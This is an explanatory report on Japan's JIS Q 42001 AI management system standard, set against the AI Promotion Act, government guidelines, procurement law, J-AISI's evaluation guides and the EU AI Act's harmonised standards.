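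JIPDEC cites ISMS-AC's membership of this global organization as a sign that its work is internationally consistent, but membership alone does not make AI certificates equivalent. A foreign customer can accept a certificate from SGS Japan, but as of June 2026 ISMS-AC had not signed an agreement that would assure the customer that the certificate is equivalent.

Large certification bodies can partly avoid this problem by getting accredited in several countries. By March 2026, BSI had accreditations from the United States, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands (BSI, 2026). A Japanese exporter might therefore choose a certification body whose accreditation its main customers already know, even if ISMS-AC has not accredited that body for AI.

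### No JIS mark for a management system

Although JIS Q 42001 is a Japanese Industrial Standard (JIS), certification to it does not allow a company to use the JIS mark, the official sign that something conforms to a JIS. Articles 30 to 33 of the Industrial Standardization Act provide for the mark only on industrial goods, processing techniques, digital records (which include software) and services. Article 34 prohibits businesses from putting the mark, or anything confusingly similar, on their goods, software or service documents in any other case.

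The mark also requires a different kind of certification. For goods and software, a body registered with the minister normally tests samples against the relevant JIS and checks the producer's quality controls. An AI program could in principle carry the mark if a JIS set requirements for the program itself and the program passed such tests. An audit to JIS Q 42001 cannot provide those test results.

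A certified company can still advertise its certificate. The rules for certification bodies allow a statement on product packaging if it names the company, the type of management system, the standard and the certification body, and does not imply that the product itself is certified. The vendor of the screening tool could write that its AI management system has ISO/IEC 42001 certification, but not that the tool does.

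## The standard's place in Japanese AI law and guidance

JIS Q 42001 is voluntary, and Japan's main law on AI does not mention it. The standard can still become binding in practice, because customers can write it into contracts and public bodies must respect Japanese Industrial Standards when they set certain rules.

### What the AI Promotion Act requires

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025. Its official English title begins *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization* (2025). Most of the act's 28 articles promote the development and use of AI in Japan, committing the state to support research, share computing facilities and data sets, train specialists and educate the public. However, Article 3 recognizes that improper use of AI can lead to crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement.

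Four articles matter most to businesses:

- Article 7: businesses should try to use AI to become more efficient and create new industries, and they must cooperate with national and local government measures.
- Article 13: the state must issue guidelines that follow international norms.
- Article 16: the state studies cases in which misuse of AI has infringed people's rights, and gives businesses guidance and advice based on the results.
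- Article 18: the government must adopt an AI Basic Plan.

Businesses "must cooperate" under the Act, but it has no penalties for those that refuse. Article 16 also gives officials no power to enter premises or demand documents. Under the Industrial Standardization Act, by contrast, officials can inspect companies certified to use the JIS mark, and a company that misuses the mark and fails to remove it faces a fine of up to 100 million yen.

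If dozens of parents returning to work complained about the food manufacturer's screening tool, the government could study the case and advise the firm to change its practice. If the firm declined, the government could not fine it under the AI Promotion Act, although other laws would still apply.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* describes the Act as a significant transition from Japan's soft-law approach, which relies on guidance that is not legally binding. J-AISI's *Factsheet of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), published after the Act was fully in force, still describes soft law as the main way Japan promotes AI safety. J-AISI's description is closer to what a company would notice, because businesses still decide whether to follow official guidance, even though the Act gives that guidance a basis in statute.

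### Which documents mention the standard

On 19 December 2025, the AI Strategic Headquarters, a cabinet body chaired by the prime minister, adopted the main guideline under Article 13, the *Guideline for Ensuring the Appropriateness of Research & Development and Utilization* (2025). It lists ten things to consider, including fairness, safety and privacy. It deliberately gives no single definition of appropriate AI and relies on voluntary efforts. Under the guideline, businesses should set up AI governance for the whole life of a system, involve management, train staff and keep improving, which is close to what JIS Q 42001 requires.

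Two footnotes in the guideline mention ISO/IEC 42001. One gives it as an example of the international standards businesses should use. The other suggests a management system based on it as a possible way to control AI risks, and adds that disclosing such work should raise a company's value. Neither footnote recommends certification. The guideline does not mention JIS Q 42001, although the METI minister had established it four months earlier.

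A company can meet the standard without following the whole guideline. Under the guideline, for example, AI businesses should respond as far as possible to requests for information about training data and prepare for system failures. They should also warn users against behaviour that could lead to unfair bias in hiring, which applies directly to the vendor of the screening tool. The vendor could list the guideline among the requirements its management system addresses, and its auditors would then check this too.

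Ministries and trade bodies circulate guidance of this kind. On 3 March 2026, the health ministry asked the Japan Hospital Association to pass the guideline on to its members, describing it as a way to encourage voluntary efforts. The guideline mentions ISO/IEC 42001 in its footnotes.

The cabinet adopted the first AI Basic Plan on 23 December 2025. The law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2026) notes that the plan emphasizes "trustworthy AI" and aims to make Japan the easiest place in the world to develop AI. A mid-2026 draft of the second plan, *人工知能基本計画（案）*, calls for quicker use of Article 16 and continual review of the AI Promotion Act. The draft's governance section combines legal rules, technical measures and better management within organizations. JIS Q 42001 is an obvious tool for improving management, but the section mentions neither it nor ISO/IEC 42001. It refers only to participating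 in the AI work of JTC 1, the joint committee of ISO and IEC.

METI and the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications also publish the AI Guidelines for Business, a set of voluntary measures for developers, providers and users of AI. J-AISI's factsheet lists these under government guidelines but puts ISO/IEC 42001 under private-sector guidelines, next to a financial association's guide to generative AI. The private-sector category suits ISO/IEC 42001 better than it suits JIS Q 42001, which has a minister's authority.

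### How a voluntary standard can bind

Most directly, the food manufacturer could require by contract that the vendor of its screening tool keep its ISO/IEC 42001 certification for as long as the manufacturer uses the tool. If the vendor let the certificate lapse, it would breach the contract, and the manufacturer might be able to end the deal or claim damages. The clause should name the tool, because otherwise a certificate for another product might satisfy it.

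A public body can use its buying power in the same way, by requiring certification or favouring certified bidders. The draft Basic Plan presents good government procurement as a way to make AI across Japan more reliable and transparent. Ministries already have a guideline, dated 27 May 2025, on buying and using generative AI. It provides for Chief AI Officers to oversee the use of generative AI and its risks.

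Unlike private buyers, national and local governments also have a legal duty to respect Japanese Industrial Standards. The duty, set out in Article 69 of the Industrial Standardization Act, applies when they write specifications for industrial goods they buy and when they set criteria on any other subject the Act covers, including how businesses manage themselves. A city that wanted bidders for a benefits chatbot to show that they manage AI properly would therefore have to take JIS Q 42001 into account before writing its own requirements.

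This duty is limited. It applies to governments, not companies, and only when a government decides to set criteria, and the Act has no penalty for ignoring it. To "respect" a standard does not necessarily mean to require it, so the city could probably depart from JIS Q 42001 for a good reason. But Article 69 refers only to Japanese Industrial Standards, so ISO/IEC 42001 did not have even this legal effect in Japan until the minister adopted it.

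### J-AISI's guides and a leaking chatbot

J-AISI publishes three guides that help people examine an AI system or its data:

- The *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* covers what to check in a system and gives example items.
- The *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* covers how to attack a system on purpose to find its weaknesses.
- The *Data Quality Management Guidebook* covers the quality of the data a system relies on.

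JIS Q 42001 instead governs the organization responsible for the system. In an imaginary example, an online shop's customer service chatbot sometimes reveals one customer's address to another. A red team poses as customers and obtains an address in 6 of 300 attempts. A check of the data shows that this happens because the shop trained the chatbot on old support emails without removing the addresses.

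The standard requires the shop to make someone responsible, consider harm to customers in its impact assessment, and find and correct the cause of the failure. It does not supply the attacks or the data check.

The division between system and organization is useful but inexact. Annex A includes controls on preparing data and keeping event logs, so auditors would see some evidence about the chatbot itself. The data guidebook, as its title suggests, is partly about management. But the standard doesn't require auditors to attack the chatbot, so the shop could hold a valid certificate while the chatbot was leaking addresses.

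A certificate would not excuse the leak either. Japan's law on personal information sets duties for businesses that handle such data, whether or not they are certified. Under the AI Promotion Act, the government could also study the leak and advise the shop.

### Whether certification is enough

J-AISI's conformity assessment group argued in April 2026 that existing forms of certification do not suit AI well enough:

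1. AI services keep changing, both in their technology and in how people operate them.
2. Many parties usually help to provide a service, so an assessment has to consider the whole supply chain.
3. Existing schemes assess organizations, products and people separately, and each assessment is a one-off.
4. Certification of AI management systems therefore cannot secure AI governance on its own.

The shop's chatbot fits this description of AI services. A model developer, a cloud company and a software firm may all contribute to it, and any of them could change something at any time. Calling management system certification a one-off is less accurate, because the yearly audits and repeated risk assessments are meant to catch changes, and the standard has controls for suppliers. But much can change between audits, and the shop's auditor does not audit the model developer. The conclusion is therefore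 sound, though it gives no reason to think certification is useless.

Five of the six organizations J-AISI lists as taking part in the group accredit, certify or write standards. New schemes would bring them work, so the group is not a neutral judge of how much assessment AI needs. For the following year, it planned to invite industry associations and others from the side being assessed.

### The exercise on people and machines

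To work out what a better assessment would include, the group studied human-machine teaming, in which people and AI work together to provide a service. Members considered six things that could be assessed and discussed what they would and would not want to happen in each case.

| Object | What members wanted to assess | Difficulty or doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Service | Whether results for the end user are correct and transparent | Services differ, and terms such as "appropriate" are hard to define |
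| Machine | Whether it behaves predictably and gives people useful information | The level required depends on whether the person or the machine takes the lead |
| Person | Whether they understand the machine and can judge its output | Tests of knowledge and skill may not be enough |
| Team | Productivity, dependence on technology and who is responsible | It may matter little to end users |
| Organization | How it manages training of the AI, plans for staff and divides responsibility | The assessment has to fit with ISO/IEC 42001 |
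| Interaction | How people and machines divide tasks and coordinate | It may matter little to end users |

One example in the discussion was a restaurant where a robot carries food to the tables under a manager's supervision. A customer might suddenly step into its path. Testing the robot can show whether it stops in time, but not whether the manager knows when to intervene or whether the restaurant has decided who deals with an accident.

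The group tentatively proposed judging the service by combining assessments of the organization, the machine and the person. The organization would be assessed under ISO/IEC 42001, including the team and the interaction. Some members thought that ISO/IEC 42001 already broadly covers everything except the machine and the service, so the most important addition would be a way to certify the machine. Another suggestion was to leave people out of conformity assessment.

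Several members stressed that the organization that provides or operates an AI system is responsible for it, so assessing organizations is important. This is a good reason to keep ISO/IEC 42001 at the centre of the scheme. The machine still needs testing, because establishing that a restaurant is responsible for its robot's collisions does not show whether the robot will stop to avoid them.

Nobody has decided who would set the combined scheme's rules and run it. The group considers this beyond its remit and wants the relevant ministries to take part. The decision could determine how much testing a machine needs and whether it must be tested again after an update.

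### Joint and integrated certification

Microsoft and the consultancy EY proposed a similar idea, joint certification, in a white paper on privacy management. Auditors would assess the main clauses of a management system standard in the usual way, but the controls in its annex under the rules for certifying products. EY and Microsoft also recommended this approach for other management system standards, especially ISO/IEC 42001. For the leaking chatbot, an assessor might then check that the shop has chosen and reviewed a control, and also test whether it keeps addresses private.

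J-AISI's group points out that certification for the JIS mark already assesses a product together with its maker. Frequent software updates are a harder problem, since companies redesign ordinary goods far less often. International committees are expanding ISO/IEC 17067, which used to cover only product certification schemes, to cover schemes for every kind of conformity assessment, and a joint working group is writing ISO/IEC 42007 on schemes for AI systems.

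Shimpo began with a much more demanding plan. In 2023, Shimpo argued that Japan should stop relying on voluntary efforts and proposed:

- Japanese technical standards for AI, with a legal duty for businesses that develop, import, sell or provide it to meet them
- a compulsory mark, modelled on the PSE safety mark for electrical appliances
- a management system standard that businesses would have to meet to get the mark
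- an independent commission to supervise the use of AI.

Shimpo preferred this to following the EU's standards, but admitted that it would be difficult because work on international standards had already begun. The PSE mark was also an awkward model because it applies to electrical products, and many AI services are not electrical products.

Japan now has a national standard for AI management systems, but it is voluntary and identical to the international text. The AI Promotion Act did not create a compulsory mark or an independent commission. By 2025, Shimpo was proposing "integrated certification" of a product together with its maker's management system. The term "integrated certification" normally refers to a single audit of several management systems, such as those for quality and information security.

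Shimpo is developing the idea for cybernetic avatars, which are robots or digital characters that can stand in for a person. The planned scheme would use JIS Q 42001 for management, JIS Q 42005 for impact assessment, and standards such as ISO 13482 for robot safety. Because it would be voluntary, it wouldn't need a new legal duty and so would be easier to start than the 2023 plan, but the makers of the riskiest avatars could choose not to join.

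### How the EU links standards to law

The EU's AI Act sets legal requirements for high-risk AI systems, including many used in recruitment, credit scoring and medical devices. The requirements cover subjects such as risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy. Standards can help a provider show that it meets them:

1. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards on these subjects.
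2. CEN and CENELEC draft and approve the standards.
3. The Commission assesses each one and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's *Official Journal* as a harmonised standard.
4. A provider that follows it gains a presumption of conformity, so authorities assume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

Even a harmonised standard is voluntary, because providers may show compliance in another way, but the presumption of conformity gives them a strong reason to use it. If a suitable standard is missing, the Commission can adopt common specifications that have the same effect. Japanese law provides no equivalent presumption for JIS Q 42001.

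The EU AI Act dates in J-AISI's report are outdated. The report gives August 2026 for most of the Act, with a possible extension to August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The EU has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

CEN approved ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard on 13 March 2026. Under the foreword to EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026, national standards bodies in 34 countries had until September 2026 to adopt the text unchanged and withdraw any conflicting national standards. Japan likewise adopted the international text unchanged. European adoption does not by itself create a presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act.

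Shimpo explains that a harmonised standard normally has an annex that matches its clauses to articles of the law. The European edition of ISO/IEC 42001 lists only the four annexes of the original. The European standards bodies are writing a separate standard, prEN 18286, for the quality management that the AI Act requires of providers. Its draft reached public consultation in October 2025.

The vendor's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would therefore not be enough to sell the screening tool in Europe. Its procedures and records would help, but the vendor would have to show that the tool itself meets the AI Act's requirements. It could make this assessment internally, because the Act does not require an outside body for recruitment systems. The independent audit available to the vendor in Japan is voluntary.
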